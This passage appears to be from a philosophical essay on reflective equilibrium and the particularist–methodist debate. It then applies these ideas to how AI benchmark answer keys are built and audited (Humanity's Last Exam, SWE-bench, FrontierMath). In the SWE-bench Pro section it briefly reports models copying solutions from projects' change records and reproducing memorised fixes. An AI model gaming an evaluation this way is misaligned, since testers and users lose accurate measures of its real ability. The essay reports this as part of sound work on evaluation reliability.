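False beliefs can fit together as well as true ones. The philosopher Stephen Stich rejects reflective equilibrium as a test of good reasoning. In 1980 he and Richard Nisbett gave the example of a roulette player who bets on black after a run of reds. The player may also accept the rule that luck evens out. His bets then fit his rule, but he is still reasoning badly.

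Defenders can answer that Stich's player is only in narrow equilibrium, where his rules match the judgments he already had. To reach wide equilibrium, he must also consider rival rules, the arguments for them and his other beliefs about the subject. If he thinks about how a wheel works, he will see that it can't keep a record of past spins. This corrects him only because he already has other beliefs that are closer to the truth.

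For example, suppose one of ten people stole a painting, and the only evidence is what witnesses say. Each witness names the thief 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If two witnesses independently name the same person, the chance that they are right is about 62%, and if a third agrees, it is about 86%. But if the witnesses are only guessing, the chance is 10% however many of them agree. If each would be right 30% of the time on their own, but the second and third just repeat what the first said, the chance stays at 30%.

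Kauppinen and Hirvelä draw a similar conclusion from work on probability. If we have no independent reason to think that our evidence leads to truth, making our degrees of belief coherent does not justify them. They therefore favour weak foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have a little credibility of their own, which coherence can increase. They also think we can know things without coherence. On this view, a person with a muddled theory of knowledge could still know that it is raining.

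Like the witnesses, beliefs must be independent of one another for their agreement to count for much. Norman Daniels made it a condition of wide equilibrium that the background theories supporting a principle should not rest on the same judgments that already support it. For instance, we had a reason besides saving our rule to decide that Henry was only lucky to be looking at a real barn, because we already thought that the woman who happened to glance up knew she had seen a meteor.

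Coherence also has a more modest use. Stern (2004), in *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, argues that early coherentists such as F. H. Bradley and Brand Blanshard used coherence to decide which perceptions and memories to trust, since both can be wrong, and didn't treat it as the source of all justification. Stern thinks this view escapes some of the standard objections to coherentism. But it makes coherence a criterion of truth, so Bradley and Blanshard have to defend it, just as methodists have to defend their criteria. Amico made the same point about Rescher.

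Cling eventually gave up joint revision for a sceptical position. The Internet Encyclopedia's article suggests he may have noticed that he had no grounds for his own assumption that neither cases nor criteria can stand alone. Cling had also objected that coherence either needs a further reason or is arbitrary. In *A reply to Cling's "The epistemic regress problem"*, Roche argues that this objection fails.

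The witness example supports Cling's doubts if none of our beliefs has any initial credibility, because agreement among guesses proves nothing. It doesn't support them against revisers who think that many of our beliefs start with a little. A sceptic will ask where this credibility comes from. Revisers can answer, much as St Augustine did about the senses, that perception, memory and careful judgment deserve some trust until we find a reason to withdraw it. This assumes less than Chisholm's claim that we know many things, but a Pyrrhonist still wouldn't grant it.

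## Which should give way when a judgment and a rule conflict

Particularists and methodists can agree on much until a rule contradicts a judgment. Probability theory then limits how far anyone can avoid choosing between the rule and the judgment.

### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose that a rule R implies that a judgment p is false. R and p can't both be true, so the chance that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate chances. No chance is greater than 1, so

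P(R) + P(p) ≤ 1

Someone who is 95% sure that this is a hand can therefore be at most 5% sure of any rule that implies it isn't. If they are instead 95% sure of the rule, the same limit applies to their confidence that this is a hand. The inequality rules out being confident of both, but it doesn't determine which deserves the confidence.

The constraint on each premise is looser when an argument has several. If the premises together imply that p is false, then at least one of them is false whenever p is true, so our doubts about the premises must add up to at least our confidence in p. Moore found four assumptions behind Russell's denial that we know this is a pencil. Someone could consistently be 95% sure that he knows it is a pencil and 76% sure of each assumption, because four doubts of 24% add up to 96%. Each premise of a sceptical argument can therefore look plausible to someone with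 good reason to reject its conclusion.

### Kelly's case for the judgments

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, argued in 2005 that the sceptic can't win this contest, in a paper that has since appeared in French as *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*. Kelly considers what we should do when we can find no flaw in an argument against a Moorean fact. Either the argument has no flaw, or we aren't clever or well informed enough to find it. Kelly's follower of Moore thinks that, for these arguments, a hidden flaw is always the better explanation. Kelly admits that this looks dogmatic, but he thinks the dogmatism is unusually modest, since it rests on a low opinion of our ability to spot mistakes. The sceptic has to insist that an argument that appears flawless probably is, although she distrusts appearances everywhere else.

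This explains what a follower of Moore does but doesn't justify it. Moore's own justification was that common sense is more plausible than the premises of the arguments against it. Susanna Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, shows why first impressions of plausibility aren't enough. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones, and less obvious that two collections are the same size whenever we can pair off their members one to one. But these beliefs conflict, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. People who think it through usually keep the pairing principle and give up the first belief. Kelly also rejects Moore's justification.

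His own justification is about method. He uses Chisholm's terms in a slightly different sense, to describe how much weight people give to each side in a conflict rather than where they begin. Hyper-methodists give almost no weight to judgments about cases, and hyper-particularists give almost none to general principles. Between these extremes are the various forms of reflective equilibrium, which give some weight to both. Kelly then argues as follows:

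1. It is sometimes right to give up a principle because of a single counterexample, as most philosophers did after reading Gettier.
2. A sound method therefore can't give principles much more weight than judgments about cases.
3. The sceptic's argument sets one or two general principles against a huge number of judgments, such as that I know I have hands and that I know there is a table in front of me.
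4. So any sound method tells us to give up one of the sceptic's principles. Only a hyper-methodist could keep them all.

If a principle counted for as much as ten judgments, a single counterexample could never refute it. If we lower its weight until one counterexample is enough, thousands of everyday judgments will easily outweigh it. Kelly only needs to establish that the right method isn't near the methodist end of the range, not exactly where it lies.

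### Whether many judgments count as many

Rinard objects that Kelly assumes the same balance between judgments and rules must be right for every conflict. One case can sometimes defeat a principle, but it doesn't follow that many cases always do. She gives two examples in which many cases shouldn't defeat the principle.

The first is a man who commits the gambler's fallacy, expecting tails after a run of heads. Then he takes a class on probability and learns that each independent toss of a fair coin is equally likely to land heads, whatever the earlier tosses were. He finds the principle plausible, but it contradicts every judgment he has made about such tosses. If the number of judgments decided the matter, he would have to reject the principle. But he ought to keep it and give up the judgments, because they all came from the same confusion.

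Her second example is closer to scepticism. A man she calls Ordinary, who has never studied philosophy, thinks he is justified in being certain that there is a book on the table and that the sun will rise tomorrow. A philosopher tells him about demons who make people see books that aren't there, and about worlds where the sun one day fails to rise. Ordinary had never thought of these possibilities and can't definitely rule them out. He also finds it very plausible that nobody is justified in being certain of something unless they can rule out every possibility in which it is false. Most epistemologists would advise him to keep this principle and stop thinking he is justified in being certain, although they would add that he still knows about the book. The sceptic asks him to make the same change to his beliefs about knowledge.

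Particularists can reply that Ordinary changed his mind largely because he heard about a particular situation he had overlooked, the one with the demon, and that they have always allowed one case to correct our view of another. That is a fair description of how he was persuaded. But he still gave up a very large number of judgments because they conflicted with a principle, so counting judgments can't be enough to defeat the sceptic.

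Another of Rinard's examples shows why. Suppose you have always lived in a remote village. A traveller called Alice tells you about the birds of Costa Rica, and your friend Bert, who has an excellent record of detecting lies, says she has never been there. You should believe Bert. Now suppose Alice had been telling you stories every evening for months, and everything you believe about the outside world comes from her. Believing Bert would now mean giving up many more beliefs, but the stories give you no further reason to trust Alice, because you believe them only on her word. Rinard uses this example against Gilbert Harman, who held that we should resolve conflicts by making the smallest change that leaves our beliefs simple and coherent. She concludes that the beliefs that depend on a given belief are irrelevant to whether we should keep it.

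Kelly's large number of judgments may have the same weakness. If I judge that I know about the table, the hand and the rain only because I assume that perception gives knowledge, then all these judgments depend on that assumption, and adding more of them doesn't strengthen it. If I know each of them directly, as Lemos thinks, they count separately. So to tell how much the number of judgments matters, we need to know whether they depend on a general assumption, and particularists and methodists already disagree about that.

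### Whether philosophy can do what science has done

Kelly allows that experience or a scientific discovery could undermine a Moorean fact, and denies only that a philosophical argument could. Rinard thinks this combination is unstable. She argues that science can overturn common sense, and that if science can, philosophy can too.

Her main example is special relativity. We ordinarily think that a piano recital and a baseball game either happened at the same time or didn't. According to special relativity, they may be simultaneous in one frame of reference (roughly, a state of motion) and not in another, and no frame is the correct one. A rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, holds that one frame is correct but that no experiment could identify it. Both theories predict the same observations. Most physicists and philosophers prefer special relativity because it is simpler, so they must trust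 the principle of preferring simpler theories more than they trust the commonsense belief about simultaneity. That principle is philosophical, and if one philosophical claim can defeat common sense, others might too.

Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, offers a reason for treating science differently. A scientific theory that seems almost certainly false can become credible if its surprising predictions turn out to be true. Suppose we give a theory a one in 1,000 chance of being true, and it correctly predicts something we would otherwise expect to see only once in 10,000 trials. By the rules of probability, our confidence in the theory should rise to about 91%. We can make the observation without first accepting the theory. A philosophical theory that there are no chairs cannot gain support this way because, as Kelly remarks, we won't one day find that we have nothing to sit on.

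Rinard can answer that surprising predictions didn't decide between special relativity and its rival, because both theories made them. This is correct, but she understates the role of the observations, which had already cast doubt on the ordinary assumption that clocks and light signals could, at least in principle, tell us whether two events were simultaneous. By the time simplicity was used to choose between the theories, people could keep the commonsense belief only by accepting a fact that nobody could ever detect. Observation has not supported a sceptic's principle in this way.

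Another objection is that beliefs about simultaneity are less basic than the belief that I have hands. Rinard replies with an imaginary hospital where people donate their hands to cure cancer. Surgeons replace the hands with artificial ones that look and feel the same and need no time to heal. A donor who wakes up and sees what look like her own hands should believe that they are fake. She relies on the assumption that this explains her evidence better than a conspiracy of lying doctors would. So a judgment about hands can give way. But the donor also relies on particular knowledge, such as what the doctors told her and what she agreed to. Chisholm already allowed us to distrust our senses on a particular occasion when we have a positive reason to, so a particularist can accept the donor's conclusion.

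Rinard also says that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, and concludes that an argument succeeds if each of its premises is more worthy of belief than the judgment it attacks. This doesn't follow when there are several premises. Suppose we are 80% sure of each of three premises. Our doubts about them add up to 60%, so we can consistently be 60% sure of a judgment that the three together contradict, even though we are surer of each premise than of the judgment. A philosophical argument against common sense therefore needs either one very strong premise or several premises about which our total doubt is small. Rinard can still conclude that philosophy can overturn common sense, but doing so is harder than her comparison of single premises suggests.

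Rinard thinks the sceptic has at least one strong premise, that the way things look is neutral evidence between my having a hand and my being a brain in a vat with the same experiences. Both hypotheses predict those experiences, so she finds this premise at least as obvious as the preference for simple theories. But anyone who accepts that preference may have a reply to the sceptic, since a world with hands in it seems simpler than one with a vat, scientists and a complete imitation of the first world. Rinard denies that we can dismiss the sceptic without examining the argument, but she doesn't think the sceptic wins in the end. In other work, she argues that accepting scepticism about the external world eventually commits us to distrusting complex reasoning, including the reasoning that led us to scepticism.

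### Pickavance's two solutions

Pickavance thinks that particularism and methodism are the same position. He asks whether a methodist claims at the outset to know that her method is correct. If she does, she is starting from something she claims to know, just as particularists do. If she doesn't, her choice of method is arbitrary, and it is unclear how the method could entitle her to claim anything else, so she ends up in the sceptic's position. He concludes that the problem of the criterion has only two solutions. One is scepticism, and the other is to start with whatever claims are most plausible and compare their merits when they conflict.

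He considers two ways of keeping the schools apart. The first is that particularists start with claims and methodists start with methods, but either can easily be turned into the other. Without changing sides, Moore could replace the claim that he knows he has hands with the method of rejecting every argument that he doesn't, and Locke could replace his test with the claim that all knowledge derives from the senses.

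The second way is to say that particularists start with particular claims and methodists with general ones. Pickavance tries several definitions of a particular claim. The first counts a claim as particular if a single state of affairs is enough to make it true. "Introspection is a source of knowledge" meets this definition, though it is plainly general, because it is made true by the single state of affairs of introspection being a source of knowledge. His revised definitions either count other general claims as particular or exclude obviously particular ones, such as the claim that he has a son named Lyle. He adds that particularists are willing to start with some general claims, such as that no proposition is both true and false.

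This shows that the difference between particular and general claims is hard to define, but a distinction can be useful without a good definition. We can usually tell hills from mountains, although nobody can say exactly where the line is. We also can't always replace a method with a claim, since people can follow a rule, such as the one for ordering adjectives, without having any beliefs about it. Pickavance would ask what entitles these people to claim that the results are knowledge, which returns us to the dispute over whether meeting a correct criterion is enough.

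On Pickavance's reading, Kelly calls something a Moorean fact if we adopt a policy of rejecting every argument against it and predict that no argument will ever make it rational to give it up. This is awkward for Kelly, because a sceptic could adopt the same policy about one of her own principles. Kelly says that she would then be reasoning quite differently from philosophers in general, who give up principles when they meet counterexamples. Pickavance replies that philosophers often keep the principle instead. For example, "This sentence is false" seems to be both true and false, but very few people conclude that a statement can be both.

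He also points out that a follower of Moore may have to make sweeping changes. Most people would say that they don't know their lottery ticket will lose, but that they do know they won't be able to afford a trip to France next summer. But if I know that I can't afford the trip, it seems I could work out that I won't win the lottery. Someone who concedes that he doesn't know about the trip will have to say the same about a trip to Italy, an expensive bicycle, and so on without end. So we can't reject the sceptic's method merely because it leads to many revisions.

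Pickavance concludes that the sceptic could win, because her method is sound, but that she almost never will, because her principles are much less plausible than the claim that we know we have hands. Rinard would agree about the method and ask Pickavance to make the comparison one premise at a time. Both sides can use the same method, so the outcome depends on how reliable our judgments and principles are.

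### The danger of fitting every case

Suppose we have twenty judgments, each with a 90% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and the chance that at least two are wrong is about 61%. So if we keep amending a rule until it agrees with all twenty, we have probably built some mistakes into it. A simpler rule that disagrees with one or two of them may well be better.

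This gives methodists a limited reason to resist counterexamples. If a rule disagrees with ten of the twenty judgments, it can be entirely correct only if all ten are wrong, and the chance of ten or more errors is less than one in 100,000. We should therefore expect a good rule to conflict with a few of our judgments and be suspicious of a rule that conflicts with most of them. The calculation doesn't apply to someone like the gambler, whose errors all have the same cause.

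John Greco describes a similar worry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021). After Gettier, definitions of knowledge became steadily more complicated, until they seemed to accommodate people's verdicts without explaining them. He adds that any number of theories might fit the verdicts equally well. He still gives a reason for starting with cases, since philosophers have long proposed principles that failed, including those of Locke, Hume and Descartes. This is reasonable, but critics counted many of these principles as failures because they clashed with judgments about cases, so the history can't be wholly independent evidence that the judgments are better.

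### How far people agree about knowledge

If judgments about cases vary with a person's background, their reliability is probably well below 90%. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, reported evidence of such variation. According to *Experimental Challenges to Intuition, Pt. 1* (2007), a Harvard course handout, they surveyed undergraduates at Rutgers University and asked whether their families came from Europe, East Asia or the Indian subcontinent. In one story, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has owned a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

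About three quarters of the 66 Western students said that he only believes it, which is the usual verdict among philosophers. More than half of the 23 East Asian students said that he knows it, as did about 60% of the 23 students with family from the Indian subcontinent. Weinberg and colleagues wrote that the question was still open, and that they wanted to shift the burden of argument to philosophers who rely on such verdicts.

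Groups of 23 are very small, and later studies did not replicate the difference. Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the experiments in 2015 with data from four sources, two online and two in person, and found no significant differences between the groups. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan also tested the story about the car in 2015. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, a page in a public record of replications, lists their study as a failed replication and quotes them as finding no evidence of a cross-cultural difference.

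Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues then gave Gettier cases to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In each country, people tended to deny that the lucky believer had knowledge. A later study by the group, covering 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages, again found that the verdict was widespread. Stich had helped to start the challenge, which makes it harder to attribute these results to wishful thinking.

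The findings for other stories are more mixed. John Turri and colleagues found that people attributed knowledge about as often in a story about a counterfeit object, similar to Henry's barns, as in a matching story without the luck. Psychologists working in 19 regions later tested 4,724 people with three stories and found that luck did make them less willing to attribute knowledge.

Philosophers also disagree about how much philosophical intuitions vary across groups. Joshua Knobe concluded that they are surprisingly stable, but Machery and Stich replied in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* that he had relied on a selective sample and that a wider one shows significant variation. Their claim covers intuitions about morality, free will and the meaning of words as well as knowledge, so it is compatible with broad agreement about Gettier cases.

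Jennifer Nagel's *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, a reply to Stich, adds some historical evidence. She points out that Indian philosophers such as Dharmottara, Śrīharṣa and Gaṅgeśa tested theories of knowledge against cases, as Plato and Augustine did. In one example from Dharmottara, who wrote in the eighth century, a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, walks to the spot, and happens to find water there under a rock. Gettier later used the same sort of case for much the same purpose.

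Even among people from one culture, verdicts can depend on the order in which cases are presented. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg found in 2008 that people judged a difficult case differently after hearing a clear case of knowledge than after a clear case of its absence. Jennifer Wright found in 2010 that order affected verdicts on unclear cases but not on clear ones, and that people were more confident in the verdicts that stayed the same. These results support a moderate particularism, on which a clear case can defeat a rule but a doubtful one, such as Henry's, should not.

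Agreement shows that Gettier verdicts aren't a local habit, but it is weaker evidence that they are right than it looks, because people in every country also commit the gambler's fallacy. Nobody can look up whether Bob really knew. To find out how often judgments are right, we have to turn to subjects where the answer eventually becomes known.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of trained clinicians with those of a simple statistical formula. The predicted outcomes included whether a patient would respond to treatment, a student would do well or a prisoner would break parole. In all but one study, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

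In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing formulas with expert judgment. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%, while the rest were close. More experienced experts didn't close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues put the formulas' advantage at about 13%. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues looked at hiring and university admissions. They found that assessors' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance when the assessors combined test scores and other information in their heads, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined the information.

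These results count heavily against the idea that a confident judgment about a case should always defeat a rule. Many of the experts had years of training and were judging the kind of case they knew best. An expert who overrules the formula whenever it seems wrong will often make the prediction worse. Meehl described an exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But people tend to see such exceptions where there are none.

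Particularists have a good reply. In the usual study, researchers built the formula from records of people whose outcomes they knew, then scored the formula and the experts on other people whose outcomes they also knew. Somebody had to recognise that a particular patient had relapsed or that a particular prisoner was back in jail. The studies could show that the formula beat the experts only because everyone trusted these judgments more than either set of predictions. So the research shows that judgments about what has happened in particular cases can support a rule that is better than judgments about what will happen. It doesn't show that a rule can establish its own authority, as a methodist about all knowledge would need it to.

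Formulas sometimes depend less on known outcomes than this suggests. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas often beat experts even when nobody has fitted them to past outcomes. Choosing sensible predictors and weighting them equally can be enough. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula weighs the same evidence the same way every time, which a person may fail to do when tired.

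Goldberg's result is encouraging for people who revise cases and rules together, because it shows that a rule drawn entirely from someone's judgments can correct some of those judgments. But the formula removes only inconsistent errors. If a clinician always gave too much weight to one test score, the formula would too, and a formula that imitated the gambler would be wrong about every long run of heads. Goldberg could tell that his formulas had improved on the clinicians because he could compare both with the recorded diagnoses. We have no such record for Henry and the barn, so if a rule disagrees with our verdict about him, we can't check which is right in the same way.

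## Evaluating an AI system from trusted judgments of its answers

People who test AI systems often try to create the kind of record that Goldberg had in his patients' diagnoses. Experts settle the right answers to a set of questions, and the testers count how many of a system's answers match.

Comparing them with Chisholm is again an interpretation, but it fits quite well. They start with verdicts on particular answers that they think they can trust, and use those to judge how good the system is.

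### Marking without a theory

A teacher can mark a page of sums without a theory of mathematical ability. She knows that 17 times 6 is 102, so she marks 112 wrong. Testers can judge an AI system's answers in the same way. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is and whether AI systems understand anything, but they can usually agree on whether a program crashes or a translation has left out the word "not". If they had to settle the theoretical questions first, they couldn't start testing.

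A mistaken judgment also has a limited effect. Correcting one wrong entry in an answer key of 1,000 changes the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But testers who start from a mistaken theory of good performance might misjudge every answer. Chisholm preferred particular cases to Locke's criterion for much the same reason.

Chisholm had to get from his cases to general principles about perception and memory, but a tester may only want to know how many questions the system got right. People who use that score to predict how the system will do at other tasks are also assuming that the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability its makers claim it does. Researchers who review benchmarks often question this assumption.

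All of this depends on the testers knowing the right answers.

### How an answer key is made

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, released it in 2025. As Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, and the organisers offered prizes of up to $5,000. A question went through these steps:

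1. The contributor wrote a question with one short, definite answer, and explained the solution.
2. Several leading AI models tried to answer it. The question went forward only if they all failed, or, for a multiple-choice question, if no more than one succeeded. About 70,000 attempts left roughly 13,000 questions.
3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject scored the question and suggested improvements.
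4. The organisers and a group of trained reviewers chose the final set.
5. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and checked each report.

The reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so for the hardest questions, the answer key relied largely on the judgment of the people who wrote the answers.

Programming benchmarks often get their answer keys from the history of real software. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, uses problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects and programmers later fixed. Its answer key is a set of tests. Some failed before the programmer's fix and passed afterwards, and others check that a fix doesn't break anything else. The AI system gets the report and the old code but not the tests, and its fix has to pass all of them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these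 problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Mathematicians write the problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The AI system submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula.

All three benchmarks make marking easy by asking for answers that a computer can run or compare with a key. The people who write the key still have to know the correct answers.

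### If one entry in ten is wrong

Suppose an answer key has 1,000 entries and 100 of them are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly will match only the 900 right entries, so it scores 90%. A system that has memorised the key, errors included, scores 100%, so anyone who looked only at the scores would choose it.

A system that has memorised part of the key can outscore a perfect system. Suppose 90% of the key is correct, and a system can work out the right answer to 80% of the questions but also saw 70% of the key during training. It matches every entry it saw and about 72% of the rest (80% of 90%), so its total is about 92%. A perfect system would match only 90%.

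If no system has been exposed to the key and the errors fall at random, the harm is smaller. With 10% of the key wrong, a system that is right 80% of the time scores about 72%, and a perfect one scores 90%. The scores still rank the two systems correctly, and the gap shrinks only from 20 points to 18. As scores approach 90%, there is less room for them to show improvement. A score well above 90% is a warning, since a system can only get it by matching wrong entries.

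Testers therefore need to know how many of their entries are wrong, and the scores can't tell them.

### Correct programs that fail

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review to determine whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the benchmark. The review covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

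In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one report was a request to add information to the diagrams that a tool draws of programs. The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the report never mentions, so a system that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. In 26 others, the tests covered more than the report did. One report described a single missing solution in a mathematical routine, but the programmer had fixed three problems at once and the tests check all three. The last seven had various other faults.

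The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because a good model kept failing them, and faulty tests are likely to turn up among such problems. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty, but the engineers didn't review them. o3 could solve those problems, which shows that their tests accept some solutions but not that they reject bad ones.

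Three engineers had reviewed each of the faulty problems in 2024 and approved it. They probably weren't careless, since anyone reading a test on its own has to imagine the correct solutions it would reject, whereas a model's failed attempts provide actual examples.

OpenAI had an interest in blaming the tests, since its own models were failing them, but it also published evidence against its models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the report doesn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which later version of the software had introduced it. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the published fix or the exact wording of the report for certain problems. These models resemble the system that has seen part of the answer key.

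OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

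- AI agents (models that can run programs and search through files) investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This route counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers judged each task from the instructions, the tests and the original fix before they saw any of the automated analysis. This route counted 249, or 34.1%.

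OpenAI's own estimate is about 30%. The engineers and the agents mostly agreed about what was wrong, and "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks. They differed most over tests that are so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. These faults raise a system's score, so an audit that misses them will make systems look better than they are.

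Some of the passes must also have come from broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses others. Some may not have been the models' own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

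### Keeping the questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong. This keeps the exam hard, but it also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong for 50 of them. If the models can answer 90% of the other 950, the filter removes 855 and keeps 95. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because even a right answer to them is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of submissions to about a third of accepted questions (50 out of 145).

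These figures are invented, but the rule will have a similar effect whenever the models know many of the answers. The next reviewers would have had to catch the faulty questions, with about five minutes for each question they reviewed.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research. It concluded that about 29% were incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

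The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*. They had done two rounds of checks before the release, each on a sample of 200 questions (the earlier preprint gives 300). Students from leading American universities solved the questions in full, and the organisers, authors and students discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised other questions of the kinds that had caused trouble. After the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers.

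They also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions of the kind FutureHouse had criticised, and put the disagreement at about 18%. If they counted every question that a single expert disputed, the figure rose to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's. They gave three reasons for preferring their own count:

- One reviewer often knew something that the others didn't, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.
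- Some answers came from the contributors' own experiments, so a search of the literature wouldn't confirm them.
- Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible of the options, and critics had judged them as if they were open questions.

The point about multiple choice is good if the question makes clear what it is asking for. The appeal to unpublished experiments is weaker. The contributor may well be right, but nobody else can check, so a tester who relies on the answer is trusting an outside authority without a reason of their own, which Mercier warned against.

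The gap between 18% and 25% is awkward for a particularist. Both figures come from the same judgments about the same questions, but the organisers used different rules for when an expert's objection should overturn an entry, and we can't choose between those rules from the judgments alone. Waiting for agreement before overturning an entry protects a right answer that only one person can defend, but it may also let an author who argues well save a wrong one. A particularist can fairly reply that under either rule the key has far too many doubtful entries for anyone to trust small differences between high scores.

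### Whether disagreement counts against the key

When a system's answer differs from the answer key, testers usually mark the system wrong. Under the entry rule for Humanity's Last Exam, models' failures also counted as a sign that a question was hard. OpenAI's auditors treated o3's failures as a reason to look for faults in the tests. A failure can be evidence of a hard question or a faulty test, depending on how good the system is.

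Suppose the key is right on 90% of the questions, the system's errors are independent of the key's, and the two never make the same mistake. If the system is right 95% of the time, it will disagree with the key on 14.5% of the questions:

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145

The key is wrong on 10% of all questions, and the system disagrees with it on every one of those. They disagree on 14.5% of all questions, so when they disagree, the chance that the key is wrong is 0.10/0.145, or about 69%. If the system is right only 30% of the time, they disagree on 73% of the questions, and that chance falls to about 14%, hardly more than the 10% for all questions.

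This explains why auditors had little reason to consult AI systems when the systems scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, and much more reason when systems were solving four fifths of a programming benchmark. But it also makes the evaluation circular again, because we need to know how accurate a system is to decide how much its disagreement counts against the answer key, and we wanted the key to measure that accuracy.

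Auditors avoid this problem by using the system only to decide where to look. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, using AI to flag possible errors and people to confirm them. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a notice dated 11 May 2026 says that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems, that Epoch AI believed most of these findings, and that corrected scores would wait for a thorough human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the new version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. This is higher than the AI review's figure, though it may include errors that Epoch AI would not have called fatal.

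Mathematicians had written and vetted all these problems, and the errors survived until AI systems helped to look for them. The particularist can accept this, because people can judge an objection by the reason given for it, whoever produced it. If an AI system says that a line in a proof doesn't follow, a mathematician can read the line and see whether the objection is right without knowing anything about the system's record. In the same way, an engineer can see that a test requires a name that nobody was told to use. Such checks fail when no person can follow the reason, or when the people who check it are inclined to make the same mistakes as the system.

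Another drawback of using disagreement as a guide is that it uncovers only some of the errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and the system disagrees with 85 of them and agrees with 15, perhaps because it has seen the key. Auditors who look only at the disagreements will correct the 85, and each correction will either raise the system's score or leave it where it was. They will miss the 15 entries that give the system marks it doesn't deserve. They could guard against this by also checking a random sample of the questions on which system and key agree. The random samples checked for Humanity's Last Exam were useful in this respect because they didn't depend on any model's answers.

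### Graders who change their criteria

The questions discussed so far have had fixed right answers, even where people got them wrong. Many uses of AI, such as summarising documents or replying to customers, have no single right answer, so somebody has to decide what counts as a good one.

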